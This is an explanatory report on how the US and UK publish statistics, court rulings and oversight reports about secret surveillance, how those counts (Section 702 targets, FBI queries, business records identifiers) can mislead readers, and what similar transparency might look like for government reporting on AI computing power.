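# Publishing statistics and court rulings about secret monitoring, and what could be published about the monitoring of computing power

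## What is published about secret monitoring, and why?

Governments monitor some people and companies without telling them. Intelligence agencies read the email of suspected spies, and investigators demand customer records from banks and telephone companies under orders that can forbid the company to mention the demand. Some democracies nevertheless publish yearly statistics about this monitoring, court rulings with the secret passages blacked out, or reports by officials who inspect the agencies. These documents do not identify the people under surveillance. They are published so that the public can judge how a government uses powers that it exercises in secret.

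In the United States, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies, usually publishes this information. It issues annual surveillance statistics and reviews secret court rulings for release. In the United Kingdom, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) approves and inspects the use of covert powers, and the commissioner reports on their use every year.

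### The powers and who approves them

The main American statute is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, or FISA. It covers wiretaps and searches whose purpose is to learn about foreign states, terrorism or espionage. With narrow exceptions, the government needs an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (the FISA court), whose eleven members are ordinary federal judges chosen by the Chief Justice. The government must show probable cause, meaning solid factual grounds, to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent and that the target uses the phone line, account or building in question. As the Congressional Research Service explains in *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the judges review these applications *ex parte*, meaning they hear from the government but not the target. Their orders are secret, and outsiders generally cannot read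 them until months later, if at all.

In 2008 Congress added Section 702, which removed the need for an individual order when the target is not an American and the agencies reasonably believe the target is abroad. Instead, the attorney general and the Director of National Intelligence sent the court a certification, valid for up to a year, that described the kinds of intelligence they wanted, such as intelligence on international terrorism. They also submitted written procedures for choosing targets, handling the material and searching it afterwards. The court reviewed the certification and procedures but not the targets, whom the agencies chose themselves. Once the court had approved the package, the government could direct American communications companies to help. According to ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), the court approved two such packages in 2025, and the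 agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets that year. Section 702 was repealed automatically on 12 June 2026, but authorisations already in force continue until they expire.

The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) issues national security letters, without a judge's advance approval, to obtain telephone billing data, bank records, credit reports and other records relevant to a national security investigation. If a senior FBI official certifies that disclosure may endanger national security, an investigation, diplomatic relations or someone's life, the company that receives the letter may discuss it only with its lawyers, the staff who need to know and anyone else the FBI permits.

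Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister must authorise a warrant for the most intrusive powers, and an independent Judicial Commissioner must then approve it before it takes effect. *Policy background*, an official note on the legislation, uses the common name for this arrangement, the "double lock". The Judicial Commissioners work under the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, whose office also inspects how the authorities have used their powers. Starmer (2025), presenting the commissioner's latest report to Parliament as prime minister, said the office oversees more than 600 public authorities.

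### Why ordinary accountability fails

When police search a house, the owner knows about it and can complain or sue. If the case reaches a court, other people can learn from the judgment what the police may do. People who are monitored secretly cannot complain or sue, because they do not know about the monitoring.

In *Klass and Others v. Germany* (1978), the European Court of Human Rights considered whether people can challenge secret surveillance without showing that they were monitored. The applicants objected to a German law that let the authorities open post and listen to telephone calls, in some cases without ever telling the person concerned. The German government replied that the applicants were not victims because they could point to no measure against them, and its representative told the court that the authorities had never monitored them. The judges let the case go ahead because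 nobody can challenge surveillance that stays unknown to its subjects, and the right to privacy "could to a large extent be reduced to a nullity". They also accepted that a democracy may, under exceptional conditions, need secret surveillance to protect itself. The judgment therefore widened access to the court but left the secrecy largely in place.

The U.S. Supreme Court reached the opposite result from *Klass* in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), although the plaintiffs were in much the same position. Lawyers, human rights groups and media organisations had challenged Section 702 because they believed that the government was likely to intercept their conversations with contacts abroad. The court dismissed the case by five votes to four, holding that they lacked standing, the legal right to bring it. They would have had to show that the government was about to target their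 contacts and would use Section 702 rather than some other method. They would also have had to show that the FISA court would approve, that the interception would work, and that their own messages would be among those intercepted. They could show none of this, since they had "no actual knowledge" of how the government chose its targets.

The majority denied that its decision put Section 702 beyond judicial review, and there is one other way to challenge the surveillance in court. Prosecutors who intend to use information from FISA surveillance against someone must notify that person, who can then ask a judge to exclude it. ODNI counted six criminal proceedings with such a notice in 2025. None of the notices in 2023, 2024 or 2025 involved Section 702, the largest of the FISA programmes, so no defendant could use this route to contest it in those years.

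People who will never be monitored also have a stake in this, because they vote for the legislators who write surveillance law but cannot see how officials apply it. Law and Pluralism's *Kennedy c. Regno Unito* summarises a 2010 case against the United Kingdom, in which the European court said that "widespread suspicion and concern among the general public" has some justification where nobody can challenge secret surveillance in their own country. Governments sometimes withhold even basic facts that might allay this suspicion. LawEuro's *Factsheet* describes a complaint by a Serbian group, the Youth Initiative for Human Rights, which had asked the country's intelligence agency how many people it put under electronic surveillance in 2005 and been refused an answer.

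### What a government can publish instead

A government cannot notify every target without defeating the purpose of the surveillance. But it can publish three kinds of information about the monitoring as a whole: how often officials use a power, how they and the courts interpret the law, and how often officials break the rules.

ODNI publishes yearly totals that show roughly how often secret monitoring is used and, over several years, whether its use is rising or falling. Each total covers many cases without naming any of them.

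A count of court orders doesn't show whether the judges read a statute narrowly or stretched it to cover something that few legislators had in mind. To find that out, a reader needs the opinions in which the judges explain their reasoning, or at least the parts that officials are willing to release.

Rule-breaking usually comes to light when somebody with access to the files looks for it, and an overseer's report is the natural place to publish the findings. IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner's 2023 Annual Report*, for example, says that inspectors carried out 11 investigations into potentially serious errors in 2023. In two of them, one about the seizure of migrants' mobile phones and the other about a wrongful arrest, the commissioner decided that the error was serious enough, and the public interest strong enough, for the people affected to be told. This gave them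 the knowledge they needed to complain, which statistics cannot provide.

As soon as the first American statistics appeared, critics noticed that counting surveillance was not enough to judge it. In *ODNI Declassifies Data on Frequency of Surveillance*, the Federation of American Scientists granted that the totals gave a rough sense of scale but found in them "no basis for evaluating the utility or legitimacy" of the surveillance. The totals did not show how many operations officials had authorised on the basis of wrong information, or how many had produced useful intelligence. An inspector can answer the first question, but the second is harder to answer because none of the three kinds of publication is designed to measure usefulness.

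The division is not strict in practice. American agencies must report every breach they identify to the FISA court, so the court's opinions can also provide information about violations. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, has sued ODNI for an unreleased Section 702 opinion that EPIC says describes "major compliance problems".

### From the Snowden disclosures to the USA FREEDOM Act

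The current American practice began with a leak. In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. One of the first stories, in the *Guardian*, was about telephone records. The FISA court had permitted the NSA to collect the records of practically all calls in the United States every day (AlterNet, *NSA Collected Data on Millions of Americans Just to Investigate 248 People*, 2014). The legal basis was a FISA provision on business records, and few readers would have guessed that it reached so far.

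President Obama told the agencies that same month to declassify as much as they could about the programmes. On 29 August the Director of National Intelligence, James Clapper, promised to publish each year the number of orders under each main surveillance power and how many targets they affected, though no statute required him to. The Associated Press, in *Clapper*, linked the promise to the president's wish to convince Americans, after the leaks, that their government was not spying on them. The statistics were meant partly to reassure the public from the start, which is one reason to look closely at what they count.

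The first report, ODNI's *Statistical Transparency Report Regarding use of National Security Authorities* (2014), was published in June 2014 and covered 2013. It listed an estimated 89,138 targets under Section 702, all covered by a single court order, and 19,212 national security letters containing 38,832 requests for information. It also reported that officials had approved 423 search terms for use on the telephone records, and that 248 known or presumed Americans were the subject of searches in bulk data or of an individual business records application. Both figures were new to the public, but neither shows that the underlying collection held the records of nearly everyone in the country with a telephone. A reader who had seen only the statistics could have thought the programme was small. According to *U.S. Says It Spied on 89,000 Targets Last Year* (Zetter, 2014), civil liberties groups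 also believed that the true number of people affected under Section 702 was "orders of magnitude" higher than the number of targets.

Two years after the leaks, the U.S. Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 (*114th Congress Public Law 23*), which ended the bulk collection of telephone records and required the government by law to publish the annual statistics it had already promised. The Act also requires the Director of National Intelligence to carry out a declassification review, which determines what can be released, of every FISA court opinion that contains a significant interpretation of the law. The director must then publish the opinion "to the greatest extent practicable", with redactions if necessary. If national security rules out even a redacted version, the director can waive this requirement, but the government must publish an unclassified summary of the legal point instead.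 The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a collection of material on American court cases, lists ending "secret law" among the Act's aims.

The Act also addressed the one-sidedness of the proceedings. The FISA court must normally appoint an outside adviser, who needs a security clearance, when a case raises a novel or significant legal question. The Act gave companies an explicit right to publish figures on the orders and letters they receive, as ZwillGen noted in *USA FREEDOM Act Signed Into Law* (2015). Britain passed its Investigatory Powers Act in 2016. The commissioner it created must report annually to the prime minister, who lays the report before Parliament. IPCO's *Annual Reports* lists eight so far, the first of them on 2017.

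### Compute, and two objections to publishing

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run AI systems. It can be measured in arithmetic operations, chips or electrical power. Governments are interested in it because training the most capable systems requires a great deal of it, and because chips and data centres are easier to find and count than software. A government that knows who holds large amounts of compute has some idea of who could be building a powerful system, and perhaps of whether restricted chips have reached buyers who should not have them. This is the argument for compute reporting, a legal duty on AI developers, data centres or cloud providers to tell a government about large-scale computing. Some governments already have limited rules of this kind. Much of each report would have to be confidential, because it could reveal a company's spending, research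 plans and customers, and the location of buildings that thieves or saboteurs might target.

Compute reporting is not surveillance in the full sense, because a developer that files a report knows what it has told the government. A cloud provider's customer is closer to someone whose bank has received a national security letter. Officials can demand that the provider hand over records about the customer (a record request), and the customer may never hear of it. The public sees neither the reports nor the record requests, so it cannot directly tell whether officials enforce the rules, overreach or do nothing.

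One objection to publishing more is that it may help people evade the monitoring. Clapper (2013), in *DNI Clapper Directs Annual Release of Information Related to Orders*, wrote that more detail about how the powers are used, and against whom, "can obviously help our enemies avoid detection". In the same announcement, he promised annual totals, so he evidently thought that some figures were safe to publish and others were not. For compute, a developer could learn from published enforcement figures how rarely inspectors visit, or what size of project tends to escape inspection.

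The other objection concerns commercial secrets, and it is likely to be stronger for compute than for surveillance. A total that covers hundreds of thousands of surveillance targets reveals little about any one of them, but only a handful of companies train AI systems at the largest scale. If a government published the combined compute of two of them, each could subtract its own figure to find the other's.

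## What do the US intelligence statistics count?

Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, declassified the statistics for 2025, and ODNI (2026) released them on 1 April 2026 in the thirteenth report of the series. The report covers wiretaps, Section 702, telephone and business records, national security letters, and the way agencies handle Americans' names. Its totals differ in their unit of count. Some are numbers of court orders, and others are numbers of targets, email addresses, search terms or requests from one agency to another. Two totals for the same surveillance power can move in opposite directions, so a reader needs to know the unit before interpreting a rise or fall.

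### What the law requires and what ODNI adds

As it stood in April 2026, section 1873 of the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* requires the director to publish the number of court orders under each main FISA power every year, with a good-faith estimate of the number of targets. For wiretaps and searches that need probable cause, the director must also estimate how many targets were Americans. For Section 702, the director must publish figures on how often agencies searched the collected material for information about Americans, and on how many ordinary criminal investigations of Americans the FBI opened because of that material. The number of such investigations was zero in 2023, 2024 and 2025. The section also requires the number of national security letters and of the requests they contain. It still covers a scheme for collecting call records that the NSA suspended in 2019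 and whose legal basis expired in 2020.

The law allows a range instead of a number only for the estimates of phone numbers and email addresses collected under FISA's smaller powers. If such an estimate is below 500, ODNI can publish it as "fewer than 500". The report is due in April, but ODNI released the statistics for 2024 on 5 May (ODNI, 2025).

Some of the figures go beyond the statutory list. The NSA must tell Congress how often it reveals Americans' identities from Section 702 material to other agencies. ODNI also publishes this number, following a 2014 recommendation by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog. An internal policy, rather than a statute, requires the figures on requests for such identities across all the intelligence agencies. ODNI published figures on the FBI's searches for Americans for several years before Congress required it.

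ODNI defines "U.S. person" more broadly than section 1873 does. The statute covers people the agencies know to be citizens or permanent residents. ODNI also includes people they only presume to have that status, as well as companies and associations, so some of its totals are larger than they would be under the statute's definition.

The main totals for the past three years are as follows.

| What ODNI counted | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
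|---|---|---|---|
| Orders under the probable-cause powers | 352 | 342 | 278 |
| Targets of those orders | 759 | 602 | 606 |
| Section 702 orders | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Section 702 targets | 268,590 | 291,824 | 349,823 |
| Business records orders | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| Phone numbers, email addresses and similar identifiers collected under those orders | 5,421 | 63,260 | 268,369 |
| National security letters | 11,158 | 10,854 | 8,865 |
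| Requests in those letters | 32,946 | 37,267 | 29,203 |
| U.S. identities that the NSA revealed on request | 31,330 | 12,873 | 24,487 |

### Orders and targets

In these statistics, an order is a decision by the FISA court to grant or refuse a government application. A renewal counts as a new order, because the government has to apply again and the court has to check again that the application meets the legal requirements. An amendment does not count as a new order, so if the FBI discovers that a target has another email account and the court adds it to an existing order, the total stays the same. Under one FISA provision, an order to monitor an American abroad lasts at most 90 days, so monitoring one such person for a full year takes at least four orders.

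The total also includes refusals. In January 2025 the court turned down an FBI application to use a classified surveillance technique because the government had not shown probable cause for each of the places or facilities it wanted to monitor. ODNI counted this refusal among the 278 orders for the year.

A target can be a person, a group, an organisation or a foreign power. If the court approves four applications for surveillance of the same target, they count as four orders and one target, while one approved application naming four targets counts as one order and four targets. Orders under the probable-cause powers fell by almost a fifth between 2024 and 2025, while the number of targets barely changed. ODNI doesn't explain the difference, but either longer orders or more targets per application could produce it. Of the 606 targets in 2025, 49 were Americans, ten fewer than the year before.

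The number of Section 702 orders is almost useless as a measure of scale, because one order can cover hundreds of thousands of targets. The number rose from one to three for legal reasons. In April 2024 Congress changed the law and required the government to obtain fresh approval, which produced a second order that year. In February 2025 the court refused a new certification on drug trafficking. It wanted the procedures of the NSA and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) to state explicitly the stricter test that FISA sets for information about Americans. The court renewed the older certifications in March and approved the agencies' revised procedures in April. ODNI counted the refusal and the two approvals as three orders.

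The target figure is more informative, although it is not a count of individuals. Agencies collect Section 702 material by using selectors, such as phone numbers and email addresses. ODNI counts each selector as a separate target until an agency has information linking several to one user, and then counts those as one target. Someone with two phones and three email accounts could be counted as five targets at first and one later. ODNI defends this rule as a way to avoid understating the number of people targeted, and the figure probably does overstate that number in many cases. But an organisation with many members can count as a single target.

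By this measure Section 702 has grown almost every year, and the total for 2025 was nearly four times the 89,138 for 2013. ODNI described the latest rise as in line with previous ones, but the total grew by 20% in 2025, compared with about 9% in both 2023 and 2024. ODNI gives only general reasons for changes in its figures, such as world events, new technology and changes in the government's priorities. The new drug-trafficking certification may have contributed, since it gave the NSA and the CIA a fourth category of intelligence to collect, but outsiders cannot tell because ODNI does not divide the targets by certification. Part of the rise could also come from the counting rule, if agencies added selectors faster than they linked them to known users.

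ODNI also reports U.S. person queries, which are agencies' searches of Section 702 material using a term linked to an American. For searches of the content of messages, ODNI counts the different terms used. In its example, six searches using three email addresses count as three. When NSA analysts search only the data about messages, such as the numbers involved in a call, ODNI counts every search, so using one phone number 15 times adds 15 to the total. In 2025, the NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center together used 7,724 terms to search content, and the NSA made 8,328 searches of the data about messages.

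Adding these two numbers together would be a mistake, and neither can be converted into a number of people. ODNI notes that one American might be associated with ten search terms, including a name, a passport number and several email addresses. The first total also combines two ways of counting. The NSA counts the terms it has approved, whether or not anyone uses them, while the CIA and the counterterrorism centre count only terms their staff have used. The FBI's searches are in a separate series that covers a different twelve months.

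### How three orders produced 268,369 identifiers

The choice of unit matters most in the figures on business records. The government once used its power to obtain these records for the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records, but it must now narrow each request with a specific selection term, such as a person, an account or an address. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of business records orders fell from eight to three and the number of targets from five to three, but the number of identifiers collected under the orders rose from 63,260 to 268,369. Depending on which count they followed, a reader could conclude that the power was falling out of use or that its reach had quadrupled.

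ODNI explains the count with an imaginary target, John Doe, who has email addresses with three companies. The court approves one application, and each company hands over records showing ten other email addresses that had been in contact with Doe. If those thirty addresses are all different, the statistics show one order, one target and 33 identifiers, including Doe's own three. Most identifiers in the real totals may likewise belong to people who were not targets. The average order produced about 89,000 identifiers in 2025, compared with fewer than 8,000 in 2024.

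Orders have fallen partly because the broad version of the power expired in March 2020. The government can now use it only for investigations that had begun by then, or for offences that began or occurred before that date, and the number of such cases should shrink over time. A narrower version applies to newer investigations and covers only the records of passenger carriers, hotels, storage facilities and vehicle rental companies. ODNI has identified no orders under it.

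The total of 268,369 identifiers is probably higher than the number of people, because one person can have several phone numbers and email addresses. But ODNI leaves out of the total any numbers that appear on paper receipts or in video recordings. ODNI does not explain the jump in 2025, beyond a general remark that the figure can vary significantly from year to year.

The total may have risen because of the selection terms used. Two of the three applications in 2025 did not use an individual, an account or a personal device as the selection term, according to a letter to Congress from the U.S. Department of Justice (2026). The law would have allowed an address, for example, and records selected by address could include many people. Neither the letter nor ODNI's statistics confirms this explanation.

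The same contrast appears with pen registers, which record details such as the numbers, dates and lengths of calls but not what people say. The court issued one pen register order in 2024 and one in 2025, each for a single target who was not American. The first produced 30,301 identifiers and the second 19,484.

### Letters, requests and people

The FBI can ask for several sets of records in one national security letter. If it asks a company about three email accounts, ODNI counts one letter and three requests. In 2024 the number of letters fell slightly while the number of requests rose by 13%, so whether the FBI used this power more that year depends on which of the two is counted. In 2025 both totals fell by about a fifth.

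Neither total shows how many people the FBI inquired about. ODNI acknowledges that the number of requests is much larger than the number of people, because the FBI may send several letters about the same person to phone companies, banks and credit agencies. The Justice Department gives the number of people in its letter to Congress. In 2025 the FBI made 7,519 requests about 1,962 Americans and 14,004 requests about 3,819 foreigners. It made another 7,680 requests for subscriber information only, which concerned 1,690 people whose nationality the department does not give. The FBI typically knows little about an account's user when it makes such a request.

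These three groups of requests add up to 29,203, the same as ODNI's total, which suggests that the two bodies worked from the same records. The counts of people add up to 7,471, or about one person for every four requests. That sum may count some people more than once, because the FBI counts a person twice if two letters spell the name differently or were issued under different statutes. The most useful available figure for how many Americans the letters affect is 1,962, which is not in ODNI's report and leaves out any Americans among the 1,690.

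### A single report about hackers

When an NSA intelligence report based on Section 702 material mentions an American, the agency usually masks the identity with a phrase such as "a U.S. person". An official at another agency who reads the report can ask the NSA to unmask the identity, which means revealing it to that official. The NSA may do so if the official needs to know the identity and the NSA's rules allow its release. The number of identities the NSA unmasked almost doubled in 2025, to 24,487.

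ODNI attributes the increase to a single report about attempts by foreign hackers to compromise critical infrastructure in the United States. Without that explanation, the increase would look like a surge of official interest in Americans. One report on the same subject also caused the peak of 31,330 in 2023. In its statistics for 2024, ODNI added that the identities in the earlier report were not those of individual people. It has not said the same about the 2025 report, so readers do not know whether the identities behind the latest increase belong to companies, people or both.

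Another series, the number of NSA reports that openly name an American, has changed more steadily and received less attention. The NSA can include a name in the original report when, for instance, it is necessary to understand the intelligence. It did so in 1,243 reports in 2023, 1,531 in 2024 and 2,000 in 2025. Over the same period, the number of reports with masked identities fell from 3,099 to 2,423. Nobody needs to unmask a name that is already in the report, so the unmasking total does not reflect this change, and ODNI does not mention it in its summary of the year. The figures do not measure Section 702 alone, since some of the reports also draw on other sources and the NSA cannot readily tell which source supplied a name.

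ODNI separately counts requests to unmask an identity at all 18 intelligence agencies, regardless of the legal power used to obtain the information. The agencies received 14,174 requests in 2025, up from 12,613 the year before, and refused 239 of them in full. One request can cover many identities, which is how the NSA could unmask more identities than there were requests. The 2025 total lacks figures from one agency, which ODNI does not name, so the real increase was probably larger. ODNI has promised to add the missing figures in its next report.

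### Different totals for the same court

The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts publishes its own figures on the FISA court. It counts each Section 702 certification as a separate order, even when the court rules on several at once, so for 2024 it reported three orders while ODNI reported two.

In the first version of those figures, the office blacked out the number of certifications the government had submitted, because the Justice Department had said the number was classified. The office restored it in June 2025, after the executive branch stopped treating it as secret, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*. ODNI had already disclosed in May that the government had applied in 2024 to renew its existing certifications and add one on narcotics, so the redaction was probably protecting little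 by then.

The two methods also differ greatly in how often the court appears to object. The government must normally submit a draft at least a week before it wants the court to consider an application, and it may change or withdraw the draft after hearing the judges' concerns. The Justice Department counts only final applications. In 2025, 250 of these included electronic surveillance, and the court modified the proposed orders in eight. The courts' figures also cover what happens to the drafts. They show that the court granted 157 of 257 proposed applications for surveillance or searches as proposed and changed or refused the other 100, almost four in ten, modifying 82, refusing 15 in part and refusing three outright.

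The Justice Department's letter, dated 29 April 2026, is also less precise than ODNI's report about the number of targets. It gives the number of people targeted for electronic surveillance as a range, or reporting band, of 500 to 999, of whom between zero and 499 were Americans. Four weeks earlier, ODNI had published estimates of 606 targets, including 49 Americans, for a slightly wider group of powers.

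### Corrections and gaps

ODNI sometimes revises figures for earlier years. It raised its count of unmasking requests for 2024 from 12,570 to 12,613 and noted that it had updated the data "for accuracy". It also changed the number of business records identifiers for 2023 from 5,412 to 5,421, without comment. The last two digits are swapped, so one of the two numbers may be a typing error.

ODNI also says that its counting methods do not change, but its description of the pen register total did. In the report for 2024, ODNI described the total as counting only orders that the court granted, and in the report for 2025 as counting refusals too. The difference can hardly have affected this series, which has one order in each year. In a larger series, a similar change could make a trend appear where there was none.

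ODNI publishes no totals for the intelligence that agencies collect under Executive Order 12333, a presidential order. Its figures include unmasking requests that result from this collection, but not the number of targets.

The most important omission is an estimate of how many Americans' communications the agencies collect under Section 702 when targets abroad write to people in the United States. ODNI estimates the number of targets, but Section 1873 does not require it to estimate this. Congress asked for the number of identifiers collected under pen register and business records orders, which includes those of people who were merely in contact with a target, but it did not ask for the same figure under Section 702.

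ODNI's report gives no reason for the omission, but Americans are hard to count because an email address does not reveal its owner's nationality. The agencies already rely on presumptions when they do not know whether a search term refers to an American. To count Americans accurately, analysts would have to investigate many people they would otherwise ignore, which would itself be an intrusion.

This difficulty matters much less for a rougher figure. ODNI counts identifiers under the smaller powers without working out who is American, and the law accepts good-faith estimates. A similar estimate for Section 702, perhaps based on a sample, would include many foreigners and so would not directly answer the question about Americans, but it would give some idea of how far the collection extends beyond its targets. ODNI publishes no better basis for estimating the total than the pen register order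 of 2025, which had one target and produced 19,484 identifiers. Multiplying that number by 349,823 would not give a meaningful total, because contacts overlap and a single case is a poor guide to the rest.

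## How can published figures mislead?

Most of the surveillance figures the US government has published were accurate counts, yet readers drew wrong conclusions from them. Sometimes the unit counted had little to do with what readers wanted to know. In other cases officials changed how they counted, or their systems never recorded some of the activity. All of these problems affected the figures on telephone records and on the FBI's searches for information about Americans.

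### 212 applications

Before ODNI began its annual reports, the Justice Department sent congressional leaders a short letter every spring. In its April 2013 letters, the Department of Justice (2013) reported that the government had applied to the FISA court for business records 212 times in 2012. The court refused none of these applications. About five weeks later, the Snowden disclosures showed that the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records relied on orders of this type.

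The numbers in the letters were correct, but they counted applications, so an application for one person's hotel bill added as much to the total as one for all of a telephone company's call records. One application could also lead to orders to several companies. ODNI later gave this as its reason for counting business records applications instead of orders in its first report.

Organisations that followed surveillance closely noticed the figure. The Federation of American Scientists (2013) observed that 212 was almost the same as the previous year's 205, and complained that the letters were "only minimally informative". *They're Watching*, from the American Civil Liberties Union, compared the total with that for 2009 instead and reported a 900 percent jump in requests by the FBI. Neither comparison could have revealed the NSA's collection, because the number of applications did not depend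 on how many people's records each one covered.

According to the letters, the court had modified 200 of the 212 proposed business records orders (94%), but only 40 of the 1,789 applications that involved electronic surveillance (about 2%). The difference was odd, but the letters did not describe the changes. An estimate of how many people's records the government had obtained would have revealed the scale of the collection. It would also have revealed the programme, so the government was unlikely to publish one while it kept its interpretation of the law secret.

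### Eleven targets and 434 million records

The USA FREEDOM Act replaced the bulk collection with a narrower scheme. Landau and Lubin (2020) explain in *Examining the Anomalies, Explaining the Value* that under this scheme, telephone companies supplied call records to the government only in limited ways and under an order from the FISA court. The NSA started with a target's number and obtained records of its calls, known as the first hop. It could then obtain the records of the numbers that had been in contact with the target, known as the second hop. The records did not include what people said, their names or their addresses.

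This time ODNI published the number of records as well as the number of targets. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) repeated the record totals in its study of the programme: more than 151 million in 2016, 534 million in 2017 and 434 million in 2018. The 2018 total came from just 11 targets, according to FCW, a publication on government technology. That is about 39 million records per target. A reader who saw only the number of targets would have thought the programme was very small.

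The number of records, by contrast, overstates how many people the programme affected, because it includes duplicates and telephone numbers that businesses use for marketing. The number of unique telephone numbers, available for 2018, was a little over 19 million. It is probably the best of the three figures as a rough guide to how many people were affected.

Critics used the largest figure. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, wrote that the number of Americans' calls and text messages in the programme had tripled between 2016 and 2017, the reverse of what the reform was supposed to achieve. But the figure that more than tripled was the number of records, and because the records include duplicates, it can't show how many calls or messages there were.

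The NSA recommended ending the programme less than a year after ODNI published the total for 2017, but there is little evidence that the statistics led to this recommendation. The NSA cited "logistical and legal burdens", and two members of PCLOB described errors that kept returning after the agency had tried to fix them, in a programme that cost over $100 million in three years. The published totals showed none of these problems. One critic quoted by FCW pointed out that a single wrong record at the first hop could bring in a huge number of wrong records at the second. The NSA may therefore have had no right to receive some of the hundreds of millions of records, and the total did not count those separately.

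Other evidence came from NSA documents that the ACLU obtained through a freedom of information request and the *Wall Street Journal* reported on in June 2019. The Trump administration asked Congress to renew the programme permanently even though three years of totals had been published. Publishing the totals gave opponents a striking number to use in Congress, but the errors and the cost seem to have mattered more to the NSA.

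### Why the number of FBI searches fell

The figures on the FBI's U.S. person queries have caused the most argument. Each covers the twelve months to the end of November.

| Year to November | All searches | Different search terms |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,324,057 | 852,894 |
| 2021 | 3,394,053 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 204,090 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | – | 57,094 |
| 2024 | – | 5,518 |
| 2025 | – | 7,413 |

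The two columns reflect a change in the FBI's counting method. At first, the FBI's systems could count only the total number of searches, so ODNI reported up to 3.4 million for 2021. A year later, the FBI began to count each search term only once, as the CIA already did, and recalculated the figures for the two earlier years. EPIC's *New ODNI National Security Transparency Report Reveals Steady Increase in Section 702* (2023) linked the revision to concern about the scale of the FBI's searches.

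The new method lowers the total by 13% for 2021 and by 42% for 2022. It hardly changes the fall between those years, which is 94% by the old count and 96% by the new one. It has more effect on the comparison between 2022 and 2023. Comparing the old figure of 204,090 for 2022 with the new figure of 57,094 for 2023 gives a fall of 72%, but the number of search terms fell by 52%. *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, a Just Security article from the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, presents those two figures in sequence, though it mentions the change of method. It also describes the new count as roughly the number of Americans searched for, which is an overstatement because one person can account for many terms.

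The total for 2021 was also unusually high. According to ODNI, one investigation into foreign hackers trying to break into critical infrastructure led to about 1.9 million searches, mostly run in large batches, for information on potential victims. The year 2020 is therefore a fairer starting point, and the number of search terms fell by 86% between 2020 and 2022.

Much of that fall probably came from a change in the software. Until the middle of 2021, FBI employees who searched certain databases also searched Section 702 material unless they opted out, and some did not realise they were doing so. In June and August 2021, the FBI changed the default so that employees had to opt in. An agent could have typed the same searches in 2022 as in 2020 and added nothing to the 2022 count. The change improved privacy, because those searches no longer reached the intercepted messages, but the lower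 count did not mean that the FBI had become less interested in Americans or that agents had become more careful.

The rules for searches changed at about the same time. From June 2021 a lawyer had to approve any batch of 100 or more searches, and from March 2022 searches about politicians and journalists needed approval from senior officials. In 2023 the FBI introduced penalties for repeated mistakes, required a lawyer's approval for batches of any size and removed FISA material from a system that searched many databases at once. The Dayton Daily News reported that ODNI gave a new requirement to justify a search before running it as one possible reason for the fall to 57,094. In April 2024 Congress required a supervisor or lawyer to approve almost every U.S. person query, and that year's total fell by another 90%.

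It is unknown how much each change contributed to the later decline. Congress ordered the Justice Department's inspector general to review the FBI's searches. According to the resulting report, *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025), nobody in the FBI, the department's National Security Division or the inspector general's own office had analysed the causes. Witnesses suggested that agents were tired of paperwork and audits, or feared what some of them called "FISA jail", the consequences of getting a search wrong. No witness who ran searches admitted to being reluctant to run them.

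Several officials worried that agents were no longer running searches they should run, so a falling total could mean fewer improper searches, fewer useful ones, or both. The share of searches that found anything fell from 38% in 2024 to 28% in 2025, according to a government letter described in Nextgov's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026). That share does not show which explanation is right either. ODNI argues that an empty result can be useful, for instance by showing that an innocent person shares a name with a terrorist.

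In 2025 the total rose again, by 34%. ODNI called this a slight increase, which is fair compared with the totals of earlier years but not with the 2024 total.

### One American and 49 foreigners

The FBI can run many searches at once as a batch if they have the same justification. Each search counts separately, but if even one concerns an American, the FBI's systems label every search in the batch a U.S. person query. In ODNI's example, the FBI counts a batch with one search about an American and 49 about foreigners as 50 U.S. person queries.

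The rule exists partly to protect privacy. It applies the stricter requirements for Americans, such as a written justification, to everything in the batch, so that they cover every American in it. But it also inflates the statistics, and removing duplicates does not help, because the 49 foreign terms are all different. ODNI acknowledged that even the revised totals were "almost certainly an overcount" for this reason. The error was probably largest in 2021, when the FBI ran its largest batches, so some of the later decline may have come from the system labelling fewer foreigners as Americans. ODNI reported 3,486 batch searches for 2025 but not how many of them concerned Americans, so readers cannot correct the total.

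Labelling mistakes can also make the total too low. When an agent marks a search about an American as foreign, the search is left out of the count and the safeguards aren't applied. Justice Department lawyers found more than 60,000 wrongly labelled searches in 2021, and over 90% of the errors were of this kind. After the 2024 law took effect, they found 66 such searches in their samples, or 0.6% of the searches marked as foreign. One employee following outdated guidance had made 37 of them. The rate is low, but outsiders can't use it to calculate how many searches are missing from the count without knowing how many the FBI marks as foreign each year.

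### Searches that the system did not record

In August 2024 the National Security Division, whose lawyers audit the FBI's searches, learned of a type of search that no one was counting. The lawyers cannot use the FBI's main system for Section 702 material, but they sometimes watch agents use it during reviews and training sessions, and have discovered several problems by doing so.

The system's "advanced filter function" let an agent choose a case file, or a phone number or email address under surveillance, from a menu or with a search bar. The system could then list the "participants", the people who had been in contact with the target, and the agent could select one and review that person's communications. If the participant was American, the agent was retrieving an American's messages from the Section 702 material, as a U.S. person query does.

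The FBI had not regarded this as a query, so the system did not record it or require agents to give a justification or get a lawyer's approval. The Justice Department could not audit these searches because it had no record of them. The lawyers told the FISA court about the function promptly but took several months to decide that using it counted as a query. The FBI switched the function off in early 2025, then restored it later that year after changing the system to record each use.

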